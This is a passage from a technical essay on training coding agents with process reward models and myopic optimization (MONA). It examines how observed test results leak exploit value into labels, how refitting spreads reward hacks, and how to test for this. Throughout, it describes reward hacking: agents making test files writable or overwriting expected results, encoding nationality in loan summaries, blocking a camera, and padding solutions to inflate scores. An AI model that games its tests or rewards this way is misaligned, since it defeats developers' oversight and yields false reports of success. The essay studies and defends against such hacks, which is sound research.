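An overseer who never sees how the current episode ends may still have seen how similar ones ended. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) compares this kind of learning to drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck, where each draw gives some evidence about the share of red cards. Suppose an overseer's first estimate of 0.50 for the setup carries as much weight as ten episodes. The overseer then sees on a dashboard that 20 episodes with the setup scored 0.80 on average. The new estimate is (10 × 0.50 + 20 × 0.80) / 30 = 0.70, equal to the estimate for reading the code, and more episodes like these will push it higher. The overseer has updated as a good forecaster should, but the labels now leak. Developers should therefore keep observed scores away from the people who label.

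Judging an action after seeing its outcome is worse, because outcomes influence people even when they provide no useful information. Baron and Hershey, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, including all the probabilities the decision-maker knew. In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with heart pain. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the quality of the thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

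Over seven such pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 on average. The students rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of comparisons and lower in 9.3%. Many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier ratings, so the true effect may be larger. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias too. Telling overseers to ignore the outcome is therefore a poor substitute for hiding it. The experiment was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 online participants, reports the same effect.

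A difference of 0.70 is about 12% of the students' scale. As a rough illustration, suppose an overseer adds 0.12 to an honest forecast whenever the tests passed. On the easy task at $h = 0.95$, the setup's average rises from 0.50 to about 0.62 and reading the code rises from 0.70 to 0.78, so reading the code still scores higher. On the hard task, the setup rises from 0.05 to 0.16 and honest work only from 0.10 to 0.11, so even a modest bias can make the setup score higher where honest work rarely succeeds. The real bias could be larger or smaller, because rating a surgeon's decision is different from forecasting a bug fix.

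Labellers can also learn about outcomes from reference answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) introduced PRM800K, the OpenAI dataset used to train the human-labelled PRMs in earlier sections. It contains about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 mathematical solutions. OpenAI gave the labellers the correct final answer to each problem because it could help them notice their own misunderstandings. It did not give them a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one approach. A labeller could therefore check whether a solution's final answer was correct. They could often guess that it was wrong without checking, because OpenAI had mostly selected solutions that looked convincing but had wrong answers, and only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reached the correct answer.

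This probably does little harm in mathematics, where a solution can't change the correct answer. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be showing overseers the expected test results, and a step that copies those results into the program might then look like progress. However, choosing what to label by its outcome can make labelling more efficient. In smaller experiments, OpenAI estimated that a similar selection made it about 2.6 times more data-efficient. A developer who wants overseers to label without knowing outcomes can't select this way, but could instead select steps on which overseers disagree.

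Outcomes can even affect who the overseers are. A developer might reasonably want to keep the best forecasters, and measure each one by the squared difference between forecast and result. At $h = 0.6$, the tests pass in 80% of episodes with the setup, while the agent really fixes the bug in 20%. The expected errors are:

| What the overseer does | Forecast after the setup | Error against observed scores | Error against perfectly audited outcomes |
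|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees the exploit and counts it as a success | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Does not foresee the exploit | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Foresees the exploit and counts it as a failure | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

If the developer ranks overseers by how well their predictions match observed scores, it will first remove those who understand the exploit and object to it. Accuracy bonuses and prediction market profits have the same effect. OpenAI's screening for PRM800K avoided this problem by comparing labellers with other people's judgments instead of realized scores. It admitted those who agreed with its researchers' step labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

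During pretraining, a language model judge probably learned about ways to cheat on tests, so it may foresee exploits that human overseers would miss. This foresight is useful if the judge predicts whether the agent will fix the bug, but dangerous if it predicts the agent's score. A judge that was rewarded for passing tests in its own training might also confuse fixing the bug with scoring well.

### How accurate the labels are

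Blind labels are only worth having if overseers can judge intermediate steps. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics. The ProcessBench F1 scores from the comparison of label sources by Zhang and colleagues, broken down by problem set, show where the Monte Carlo PRM fell behind:

| Problem set | Monte Carlo labels | Language model judge | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 74.0 | 60.9 | 68.2 |
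| MATH (competition problems) | 47.3 | 49.5 | 62.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 19.4 | 39.4 | 50.7 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 19.8 | 36.1 | 44.3 |

Monte Carlo labels worked best on the easiest problems and much worse on the hardest. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on them recognized 41.3% of the error-free solutions, compared with 97.1% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. This is encouraging for the use of judges, because hard tasks are where the fewest exploits are enough to cause a leak. However, the human labels came from PRM800K, so the last column reflects labeling by people who knew the answer.

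Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained a PRM without step labels or answers. They placed a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and measured the probability a language model assigned to each sign. They did this for several solutions at once, because language models judge more reliably when they can compare examples. They then trained the PRM to choose the first-error positions that were most plausible overall according to the language model. Its F1 score averaged about 48 across the four problem sets above, compared with 37 for the same language model judging one solution at a time.

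The unsupervised PRM also did well as a reward. When Gadetsky and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they saw no sign of reward hacking, whereas training with a PRM built the same way from human labels collapsed within 50 iterations. A 1.5-billion-parameter model ended up about four points more accurate with the unsupervised PRM than with a reward for correct answers. But another model, Qwen2.5-7B, learned to exploit both PRMs before training ended, through flaws in the PRMs rather than inherited exploits. The results show that a model can learn useful step scores without outcomes, but that those scores can still be exploited.

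A foresight model especially needs to be accurate on early steps, because that is where agents set up exploits. In *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) compared a process reward model trained on a language model's correctness labels with a value model trained on Monte Carlo labels. The process reward model was better at detecting errors early in a solution, while the value model was better late in it. That makes sense, because an outcome is better evidence about a step when fewer steps remain. When used to choose among many solutions by Qwen2.5-7B, both kinds of model averaged 66.3% correct answers.

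A model that added the two scores together had a higher average, 68.3%, but for a developer of coding agents the sum brings back the leak. If the judge finds nothing wrong with either early action in the running example at $h = 0.6$, the setup still leads by 0.10 times the weight on the value score.

Judging a step's usefulness seems harder outside mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) used the language model QwQ-32B to label the steps of an agent that searches for information and then answers questions. The research team labelled 50 episodes by hand and agreed with the model on 84% of steps. Xie and colleagues found 61% to 67% agreement between Monte Carlo and human labels, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

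*PRO-Step* also had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, relabel 500 samples under the same instructions. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps. The paper attributes the last figure to how subjective it is to decide whether a thought adds useful information. A foresight model has to learn this sort of judgment. If capable judges barely agree on it, the developer will need many labels per step and may still train the model to reproduce one judge's preferences.

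### Strategies that overseers do not foresee

A foresight model trained on blind labels can't learn anything that overseers don't already believe. Suppose an agent discovers that redesigning a module leads to a real fix 90% of the time, but overseers expect it to work 40% of the time. The model scores the redesign at 0.40, so the agent learns to read the code instead, which scores 0.70. More labels would only reinforce the wrong estimate. A model fitted to outcomes would correct it after a few dozen redesigns.

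Baron and Hershey's general argument strengthens this objection. They argue that judging decisions by their outcomes is most useful when the decision-maker knows a lot that the judge doesn't, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive. An advanced agent could meet both conditions. However, the argument holds only if the decision-maker can't interfere with how the outcome is measured. A surgeon can't easily hide a patient's death, but a coding agent may be able to make a broken program pass its tests. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) similarly recommends outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise.

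Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will earn less observed reward than ordinary RL, almost by definition. They reply that overseers can approve many plans they couldn't have devised, particularly if the agent explains an action before they judge it. Overseers can also label actions offline, taking far longer over a decision than a running agent could wait. Lindner told Filan that he doesn't claim MONA would match the best that outcome-based RL might achieve with a well-specified reward. He thinks it could still produce significantly superhuman systems, such as ones good enough to automate alignment research, with much less risk.

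No experiment has tested that hope on a system more capable than its overseers. The proposed help also has drawbacks. Farquhar and colleagues warn that asking for explanations makes single-step reward hacking more likely, since the agent can learn to write persuasive ones. Long investigations are practical for a few thousand decisions but not for the hundreds of thousands of labels in a dataset like PRM800K, so the foresight model would have to generalize from far fewer examples.

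Overseers' mistakes are a separate problem from their lack of imagination. Shah argues that many mistakes correct themselves. After the agent wrongly opens the menu, the overseer can see where it is and should approve going back and then clicking "Book". He expects the agent to waste a step sometimes but still be useful. This is convincing for mistakes that soon become visible and are easy to undo. But if overseers wrongly believe that deleting an old log file is harmless, they may never see the consequences, and the foresight model will repeat their error in every episode. Collecting more labels won't help if the overseers share this belief, because averaging only removes random errors.

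Hiding outcomes can also make flattery harder to catch, because a flattering answer may seem good until someone relies on it. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed showing overseers simulated outcomes to make it easier to catch. Farquhar and colleagues object that this can bring back multi-step hacks, as in their experiment with the frozen decision-maker. For future superhuman models, they think it will be safer to hide outcomes from overseers and use other methods to deal with flattery, which is a single-step hack.

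A less strict option lets overseers study audited outcomes between rounds of labelling. With a good audit, they would learn that the redesign works 90% of the time and that the agent fixes the bug in only 20% of the episodes in which it first makes the test file writable. Exploits that the audit missed would still mislead overseers, as they would a model fitted directly to those outcomes. But an overseer who notices that making a file writable often precedes success can ask why, and may find the exploit before approving another setup.

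## Freezing, refitting and the optimization horizon

A foresight model predicts outcomes under the policy that produced its training episodes, so it becomes less accurate as the agent changes. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists this as a drawback of step labels from sampled continuations, compared with human labels. Refitting the model on new episodes from the agent can address this, but if the labels are observed rewards, an exploit that was once too rare to matter can score above honest work after the refit.

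### What a frozen model can teach

Suppose the approval is the value function of the policy $\pi_0$ that produced the training episodes. For an action $a$, MONA then maximizes

$$r^I(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{\pi_0}(s_{i+1})\big] = Q_{\pi_0}(s_i,a)$$

In every state, the agent learns to take the action that would be best if $\pi_0$ finished the episode. This reasoning underlies the earlier result, Theorem C.4 in the MONA paper, that such an agent earns at least as much observed return as $\pi_0$. Farquhar and colleagues call this a one-step improvement over the expert, and imitation a zero-step improvement.

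If $\pi_0$ exploits in 10% of the episodes where it makes the test file writable, the setup scores 0.55 and reading the code scores 0.70. While the developer keeps the foresight model frozen, the setup has the lower score, whatever the agent later learns to do with a writable file.

A single round of improvement can still change a policy substantially. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, calculated exact Q-functions for 155 environments, mostly video games, under a policy that chose every action at random. In 104 of them, always taking the action with the highest Q-value was optimal. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), which added randomness to these environments, the same procedure came within 5% of the best return in more than half of them. Coding agents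 don't start from random behaviour, so these proportions won't carry over. But data from a policy that plays badly can still be enough to learn a full strategy in one round, and that strategy could be an exploit.

The fitting method matters too, because some methods improve the policy while they estimate its value. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes one, IQL, which bases its value updates on the best actions available later instead of the average action in the data. In the running example, a model fitted this way could score the setup close to 1 even at $h = 0.1$, because the exploit is the best action once the file is writable. To get the protection of a frozen model, a developer should fit it to plain averages of outcomes.

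### How a leak grows when the developer refits

The agent doesn't give up the setup immediately, even though it scores lower. When the agent still makes the file writable, it can try the exploit, which myopic optimization then reinforces as a single-step hack. Suppose this raises $h$ to 0.9. If the developer now refits the model on the new agent's episodes, the setup scores 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, while reading the code still scores 0.70. The exploit rate has crossed the leak threshold of 0.4 between the two fits, although the environment and its scoring haven't changed.

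How much practice the agent gets depends on how quickly it abandons the setup. In AgentPRM, the method for training agents described earlier, Choudhury penalizes each new policy for moving away from the previous one. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best new policy is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\; e^{\,Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

An action's odds therefore grow exponentially with its advantage in score. The table applies this formula to the running example with $\beta = 0.114$, chosen so that $h$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in the first round. The original policy makes the file writable in 10% of episodes. Each refit uses the latest agent's observed outcomes.

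| Policy | Makes the file writable | Exploits after the setup | Tests pass | Real fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 10% | 68.5% | 67.5% |
| Trained on the first model | 2.9% | 90% | 70.7% | 68.1% |
| After one refit | 21% | 99.9% | 76.3% | 55.2% |
| After two refits | 79% | almost 100% | 93.6% | 14.8% |
| After three refits | 98% | almost 100% | 99.4% | 1.3% |

The first round looks like a success. The setup becomes rarer, and both the pass rate and the rate of real fixes rise. The only warning is that the agent now exploits nearly every time it makes the file writable. This is easy to miss because the agent makes the file writable in fewer than 3% of episodes. After the first refit, the pass rate keeps rising while the rate of real fixes collapses.

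The success rate in AgentPRM also rose every round, and the largest gain, from 73.9% to 85.8%, came after the first refit. Those gains were probably real, since the household tasks offered few ways to cheat, but a chart of observed success would look much the same if the agent had been cheating.

The penalty slows this process without preventing it. Because the penalty measures distance from the previous policy, the agent can move further from the original in every round. If the developer always measured distance from the original policy, the setup would settle at 50% of episodes and real fixes at 37.5%. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this distance isn't directly related to how dangerous an action is, and that a developer who can't detect a hack will struggle to choose the right penalty strength.

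The date of the freeze also matters. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) scores an agent's steps by comparing a policy that has already been through RL with a reference policy. The method requires no further training, so it is convenient for choosing between candidate actions or monitoring a deployed agent. But if RL taught the policy an exploit, the comparison will favour the steps that set it up. By the last row of the table, the agent makes the file writable about ten times as often as the original policy did.

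### From repeated refits to actor-critic training

Alternating between estimating a policy's value and improving the policy is called *policy iteration*. With exact values for every state and no penalty, the running example needs only two rounds. The first policy reads the code but would exploit a writable file, and the second makes the file writable. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, repeated rounds eventually reach an optimal policy for the observed reward, even though the model is frozen within each round.

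The rounds can also be very short. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) describes three kinds of algorithm with one template, in which $K$ is the number of rounds. With $K = 1$, the developer fits the value model once and improves the policy once. With a larger $K$, the developer repeats both steps and completes each one in every round. *Actor-critic* training is a form of policy iteration with a much larger $K$, in which each round makes only one small update to the value model (the critic) and one to the policy (the actor).

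A developer who trains each action on its immediate reward plus a critic's score, and passes nothing back through the episode, can still end up with ordinary RL if the critic is continuously refitted. Myopic optimization removes the value of the next state under the agent's current policy, and the refitted critic adds it back. Choudhury describes AgentPRM as both policy iteration and a lightweight form of actor-critic training.

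A critic is dangerous only in some roles. Farquhar and colleagues trained a critic, or value estimator, alongside their language-model agents, with a learning rate ten times the agent's. But for MONA, they split each episode into one-step episodes before updating, so the critic did not have to predict later rewards.

A continuously refitted foresight model can also learn the value of hacks that develop late in training. In the loan task, for example, the ordinary agent's summary and decision steps came to share a code for nationality. A foresight model frozen before training would have no examples of this code, but a refitted one would learn the code's value from new episodes.

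### Horizon and noise in Camera Dropbox

MONA and ordinary RL are the two ends of a range. In between, a developer can optimize each action for the rewards of the next $M$ steps, where $M$ is the *optimization horizon*, and use approval for what comes after. Unlike a discount factor, this gives full weight to nearby rewards and none to rewards beyond the horizon. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues added the approval to the reward, set all values to zero and applied this update $M$ times:

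$$V_t(s) \leftarrow \max_a\, \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_t(s,a) + V_{t+1}(s') \,\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. Each update lets the agent take one more step into account, so $M = 1$ is MONA and $M = 50$ covers the whole episode.

With perfect approval, hacking became more common as the horizon grew. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task. This makes sense because a move towards the goal improves the ideal value by only 0.01, which even modest noise can hide. Even with large noise, some horizons still gave good performance without hacking, but this safe range is less useful to a developer who can't detect the hack and so can't tell where the range ends.

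The agent hacked less with no approval than with very noisy approval, where the errors had a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as large as the reward for a box. Errors that large probably made some steps towards blocking the camera look attractive. A developer with a very poor foresight model may therefore be safer not using it, although the agent will be less capable.

The safe horizon also depends on how long the exploit takes. In a version with four semi-transparent boxes, the agent had to place one, two or three of them in front of the camera to block it. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without causing hacking. Larger boards didn't extend the safe horizon in this way, since they lengthened the honest route as well. Farquhar and colleagues note that developers won't know how complex an exploit is and will have to guess conservatively.

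Refits similarly extend an agent's reach. Suppose an exploit needs two setup actions, both rare in the original data. The agent learns the exploit's final step first. One refit then makes the second setup action attractive, and the next refit does the same for the first setup action. In this simple case, each refit adds one action to the hack.

A longer horizon doesn't always mean more reward. In a three-step example from the MONA paper, an agent that optimizes one step ahead earns 91 and one that optimizes two steps ahead earns −91, because the route that looks better after two steps ends badly. When the horizon $M$ is greater than 1, the agent's later behaviour also affects what it learns to do now, which the researchers say makes the effects hard to predict. Heath tried horizons of 1 and 4 with learned approval and saw no strong return to hacking at either, but his runs were too short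 to show much.

The experiment in which an agent trained with MONA unlearned camera-blocking shows why the source of the approval matters when the agent already hacks. The published curve is the best of three runs by observed reward, and the other two looked similar. The approval came from the ideal policy's value function, which did not depend on the agent's behaviour, so the honest route kept scoring higher. Suppose the researchers had instead fitted the approval to the hacking agent's own outcomes. With the invented move counts from earlier, blocking the camera would have scored about 1.80 and the honest route 0.90, so the agent would have had no reason to stop.

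### Evidence from offline reinforcement learning

The most direct evidence of how much performance developers give up by fitting only once comes from *offline RL*, which trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded episodes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared one round of policy improvement with repeated rounds on simulated robots, using the same basic method for both. The "medium" episodes came from a moderately good policy and the "random" ones from a random policy. Higher scores are better.

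| Robot and data | One improvement | Several full rounds | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker, medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Half-cheetah, random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Walker, random | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Hopper, random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

Improving the policy once worked best on all three medium datasets, while improving it repeatedly helped two of the three robots with random data. For the half-cheetah, mixing a small share of medium episodes into the random data was enough to put the single improvement ahead. Goo and Niekum (2021), in *You Only Evaluate Once*, also estimated the original policy's value only once and got competitive results on part of the same benchmark.

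Brandfonbrener and colleagues give two reasons why repeated rounds of fitting can hurt. The recorded episodes become less informative about the policy as it changes, and each new policy favours actions whose value the model overestimates. When the next fit uses the same data, the overestimates persist and spread to the states that lead to them. In one of their gridworlds, a single good state gave a reward of 1, while many bad states gave noisy rewards averaging −0.5. After 100 recorded episodes, a few bad states looked good by chance, and later rounds moved the policy towards them.

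Freezing looks better in these results than it would in a comparison with fresh data. An agent that collects new episodes soon learns that the bad states are bad, and the researchers note that fresh data prevents this build-up of errors. But fresh data doesn't help with an exploit, because the exploit still earns reward in the new episodes.

AgentPRM did use fresh data, and fitting the model only once hurt performance more there. The agent trained on the first model solved 73.9% of the test games, compared with 88.1% after two refits. But when Choudhury used the first model to choose among 16 candidate actions at every turn, the same agent reached 84.3%, compared with 91.0% for the final agent with the same kind of selection. Much of the benefit was therefore available without a refit. With fewer than 140 test games, each figure could be off by several points.

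### Which schedules are defensible

The safest way to use realized outcomes is to fit the foresight model once, on episodes where every exploit rate is below its threshold, and freeze it before training a fully myopic agent. The developer also has to decide when to stop training the agent, since Choudhury found that prolonged training against a frozen model lowered the success rate. Audited outcomes on a small sample of episodes are a better basis for that decision than the model's scores.

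If the model has become too inaccurate, a developer can refit it in ways that keep $h$ out of the labels. Overseers can label the new agent's actions without seeing outcomes. The developer can also let the original policy finish episodes from the states that the new agent reaches. In the running example, $h$ then stays at 0.1 and the setup's score at 0.55. This requires extra sampling and undervalues plans that only the new agent could complete. It also fails if the agent can steer the original policy into an exploit, as it steered the frozen decision-maker in the loan task.

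A developer who refits on the new agent's own outcomes needs to check the exploit rates again, even after checking the first dataset carefully. At $h = 0.1$, the easy task needs no audit, but at $h = 0.9$ the audit has to catch 28% of exploits. On the hard task, the requirement rises from 45% to 89%. An audit that was good enough for the first model may therefore be too weak for the second. Clean or protected environments also need a new check, because the agent may have found a gap that the original policy never used.

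The developer can check for exploits before refitting. In the running example, a full audit of 1,000 random episodes would find about 10 exploited passes if the episodes came from the original policy and 26 if they came from the agent trained on the first model. The increase is a reason to fix the exploit or re-score the data before the next fit, even though the rate of real fixes also rose.

Refitting also makes single-step oversight more important. MONA leaves single-step hacks to other methods, such as a check that catches the agent overwriting the expected results. If that check fails while the model is frozen and scores the steps that set up the exploit below honest work, the damage is limited to the few episodes in which the agent still reaches the exploit. If the developer then refits the model on observed rewards, the missed exploit raises the score of every action that leads to it.

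For the same reason, continuous actor-critic updates on observed rewards are defensible only where ordinary RL would be. They have no built-in pause for an audit, and a developer who adds one after every few updates is again refitting in rounds.

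## Testing a trained foresight model for inherited exploit value

A developer can audit outcomes, protect the scoring and freeze the foresight model at the right time, and still miss an exploit, so the finished model needs testing before anyone trains an agent on its scores. Good predictions on held-out episodes don't rule out an exploit, because a model that has inherited exploit value also predicts observed reward correctly. It makes sense to start with the test that takes the least work, since a model that fails it doesn't need the others.

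### Matched pairs that differ only in a setup

Suppose the developer already knows one setup, such as making the test file writable. They save states from many coding tasks, copy each one, and make the file writable in one copy only. The foresight model then scores both copies. Changing the permission doesn't help anyone fix the bug, so the honest success rate $s$ is the same in both. If the model has inherited the exploit's value, the average gap between the scores is

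$$h + (1-h)\,s - s = h\,(1-s)$$

At $h = 0.1$ and $s = 0.5$, the gap of 0.05 is too small for the setup to overtake reading the code. But it shows that exploits have entered the labels, and a refit could push the setup over the threshold. On the hard task, where $s = 0.05$, the same gap means the continuation policy exploits about 5% of the time, which is the threshold for a leak.

The number of pairs the developer needs depends on $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the gap across pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of $\delta$, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they need

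$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 125 pairs. Measurements by Tiwari and colleagues on two mathematical PRMs suggest 0.2 is a reasonable guess. The standard deviation of the score change was between 0.02 and 0.08 when they changed only the wording of a solution, and between 0.15 and 0.35 when they broke the logic or altered the question. With $\sigma = 0.35$, the developer would need about 385 pairs.

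The pairs should come from different tasks. If 125 pairs come from 25 tasks, and gaps within a task have a correlation of 0.5, they give about as much information as 42 independent pairs. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) searches for edits that raise a PRM's score while making the answer wrong. Because edits to the same problem can be correlated, the paper calculates uncertainty over problems instead of edits.

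A gap alone doesn't prove a leak, because the model may give a slightly higher score after any change to a file. The developer can correct for this by changing the permission of an irrelevant file and subtracting the resulting gap from the original one. With this correction, the test needs about 250 pairs if the two gaps vary equally and independently. Shihab and Afrin found that confident but false checking steps raised the scores of wrong solutions, and at first concluded that the deception was necessary for the increase. When they ran a similar control, using padding with no content, the scores also rose.

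An average can also hide a leak that affects only a few tasks. A gap of 0.5 on 5% of tasks adds only 0.025 to the average across all tasks. When Tiwari and colleagues inserted false assumptions into solutions, one PRM's scores fell by 0.78 on average but hardly changed for many of the solutions. The developer should also look at the largest gaps and retest those tasks with new pairs. Even then, matched pairs can rule out leaks only in the setups that someone thought to test.

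### A planted exploit

The developer can test whether the training process would pass on an unknown exploit by planting one. They add a loophole to a small share of the training environments. For example, if the agent creates a certain folder, a later command makes every test pass. They prompt the continuation policy to use the loophole in a known share of episodes, run the usual audit without warning the auditors, and fit a copy of the foresight model to the labels. They then use matched pairs to measure how much the folder raises the copy's score.

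If the audit catches a share $d$ of the planted exploits and labels them 0, the expected gain $g$ is

$$g = h(1-d) + (1-h)\,s - s = h\,(1-d-s), \quad\text{so}\quad d = 1 - s - \frac{g}{h}$$

The developer can therefore estimate the audit's detection rate from the scores. At $h = 0.6$ and $s = 0.5$, a model with no audit should gain 0.30 from the folder. If the score instead falls by 0.18, the audit caught about 80% of the exploits.

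A gain of zero could mean that the audit caught half of the exploits or that the model can't recognize the folder. Fitting another copy of the model to the unaudited labels distinguishes these cases, because that copy should show the full gain of 0.30. If it doesn't, the test can't detect this kind of leak.

This experiment tests the training process, and the developer should never use the copies to train a real agent. The experiment's main weakness is that auditors may find a planted exploit more easily than one that an agent discovered through RL. Testing several loopholes that work in different ways gives a better estimate than testing one.

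### Audited outcomes among the highest-scored states

Unknown exploits can still show up among the states with the highest scores, which is also where training will lead the agent. The developer collects fresh episodes, takes the states in the top few per cent, and lets the continuation policy finish from each one. They then compare three averages:

| Predicted score | Observed reward | Audited success | Likely explanation |
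|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | The model inherited an exploit |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | The model overrates a surface feature |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | No problem in these states |

The first row shows the running example at $h = 0.6$. Setups occur in a tenth of the episodes, so over all episodes the predicted score exceeds audited success by 0.06, which is easy to overlook. Among states with a writable file, the difference is 0.60.

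The developer should also examine individual episodes. Suppose a tenth of the top states contain this setup and the rest lead to honest success 80% of the time. If the average prediction is 0.80 and the audited success rate is 0.74, the developer would need about 420 audits to detect the difference reliably. But 6% of the episodes pass the tests through the exploit, so about 50 audits give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

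If the training labels came from an audit, the developer needs a stronger audit for this test, because the same one would miss the same exploits again and make the predictions look correct. Having engineers read 50 programs is expensive but feasible. The test still covers only states from the current policy, and an agent trained on the scores may reach states that this policy never visits.

### Training an agent in a sandbox

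The developer can find such states by training a fully myopic agent on the model's scores in an isolated copy of the environments, for at least as long as the planned training run. They should count setups as well as completed hacks, because the agent can learn the last step of an exploit from its immediate reward even when the foresight model is clean. A rise in setups suggests that the scores reward them. In the running example, the setup is making the file writable, which the original policy does in 10% of episodes. Training on a clean model should lower that share, and training on a leaking one should raise it towards 100%.

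An agent may not hack simply because it has learned too little. The test therefore needs a *positive control*, an agent trained by ordinary RL on the observed reward, with the same starting policy and the same budget. If the control doesn't learn the hack, the absence of hacking in the agent trained with the foresight model is not evidence that the model is free of exploit value. Heath's pilot was under-trained and had no control with a matching budget.

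Ordinary RL may learn a hack faster than a myopic agent could, so a useful second control is a myopic agent trained on the copy of the foresight model that learned the planted exploit from unaudited labels. If this agent doesn't learn the planted setup, the training run is too short to reveal a leak. The agent under test should also do the honest task well.

The control has to learn the hack often enough for a difference between it and the tested agent to show. If the control learns the hack in eight of ten training runs and the tested agent in none of ten, chance would produce a difference that large less than 0.1% of the time. If the control learns it in only three of ten and the tested agent still in none, chance could easily explain the result.

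An audit that finds no hacks puts an upper limit on the true rate. If each run has a probability $p$ of containing a hack, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, so if 300 runs show no hacks, the rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. If the audit might miss 22% of hacks, the limit rises to about 1.3%.

Whether to count episodes or training runs depends on the question. Three hundred episodes from one trained agent bound that agent's hacking rate, but another training run might produce an agent that hacks all the time. If none of ten training runs produces a hacking agent, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of such runs would produce one.

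Some runs should start from a policy that already hacks, as in the camera experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, so that the result doesn't depend on whether the agent happens to try the setup.

### The learned decision advantage

If the sandbox agent hacks, the developer should find out whether the hack needs the agent's cooperation in later steps. Farquhar and colleagues measured this in the loan task with what they call the *learned decision advantage*. They gave the agent's summaries to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash model and compared the average reward for its decisions with the average reward for the agent's own:

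$$\text{learned decision advantage} = \frac{R_{\text{agent}} - R_{\text{frozen}}}{R_{\text{agent}}}$$

A low advantage means that the frozen model does almost as well, so most of the performance comes from the summary. Under ordinary RL, the advantage started low and rose as the agent developed a code shared between its two steps. Under MONA, it was about 50%, and ordinary RL ended at a similar level.

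The MONA agent wrote neutral summaries and learned to make better decisions from them than the frozen model could, so a high learned decision advantage doesn't show that an agent is hacking. The nationality swap distinguishes the two agents, because only the hacking agent's decisions depend on nationality. Once the swap has identified the hack, the advantage shows how much it relies on coordination.

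For a coding agent, the developer could have the trained agent make the setup and the original policy finish the episode. In the running example, once the file is writable, the trained agent always passes the tests and the original policy, at $h = 0.1$, passes them 55% of the time, so the advantage is 45 percentage points. If the trained agent instead edits the test command so that running it overwrites the expected results, the original policy also passes every time, and the advantage is zero.

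The low value is more worrying for a foresight model, because data from a weaker policy won't keep such an exploit's value out of the scores.

### Searching for inputs that raise the score

A sandbox agent finds only some of the ways to raise its score. The developer can look for others by *red-teaming*, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Shihab and Afrin applied five kinds of edit, at five sizes, to correct solutions to school maths problems. They kept the edit that raised the score most in each of the 25 combinations, so that one strong attack wouldn't displace the others. They counted an edit as an exploit only if it made the answer wrong and raised the score.

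On the Qwen PRM from the earlier experiments, they found 44 exploits when they averaged the scores of a solution's steps. The largest raised the score by 0.294. When they used the lowest step score instead, they found only one. The difference follows from how the two rules handle padding. If a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, adding $m$ steps with an average of $\bar u$ changes the overall average by

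$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar u - \bar r)$$

Adding four steps that score 0.95 to six steps that average 0.70 raises the average by 0.10, but it can't raise the minimum because the worst step is still there. Rewriting the worst step can raise the minimum. On harder problems, the minimum rule allowed 19 exploits, though none raised the score by more than about 0.02.

The size of an exploit matters more than the number of exploits. Shihab and Afrin found hundreds of exploits in another PRM, but the largest raised its score by only 0.005. With the Qwen PRM and averaging, the score rose on 18 of 107 problems, by more than 0.05 on nine of them and by more than 0.2 on three. A sensible cut-off for a foresight model is the difference between honest work and the setup without its exploit, which is 0.20 on the easy task and 0.05 on the hard one.

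Shihab and Afrin prove that a developer can't bound the severity of the worst remaining exploit by reporting how much of the search space they covered. In a simulation with 576 cells of known severity, they repaired every cell the search visited. With 96% of the cells covered, the worst remaining one was still 62% as severe as the original worst.

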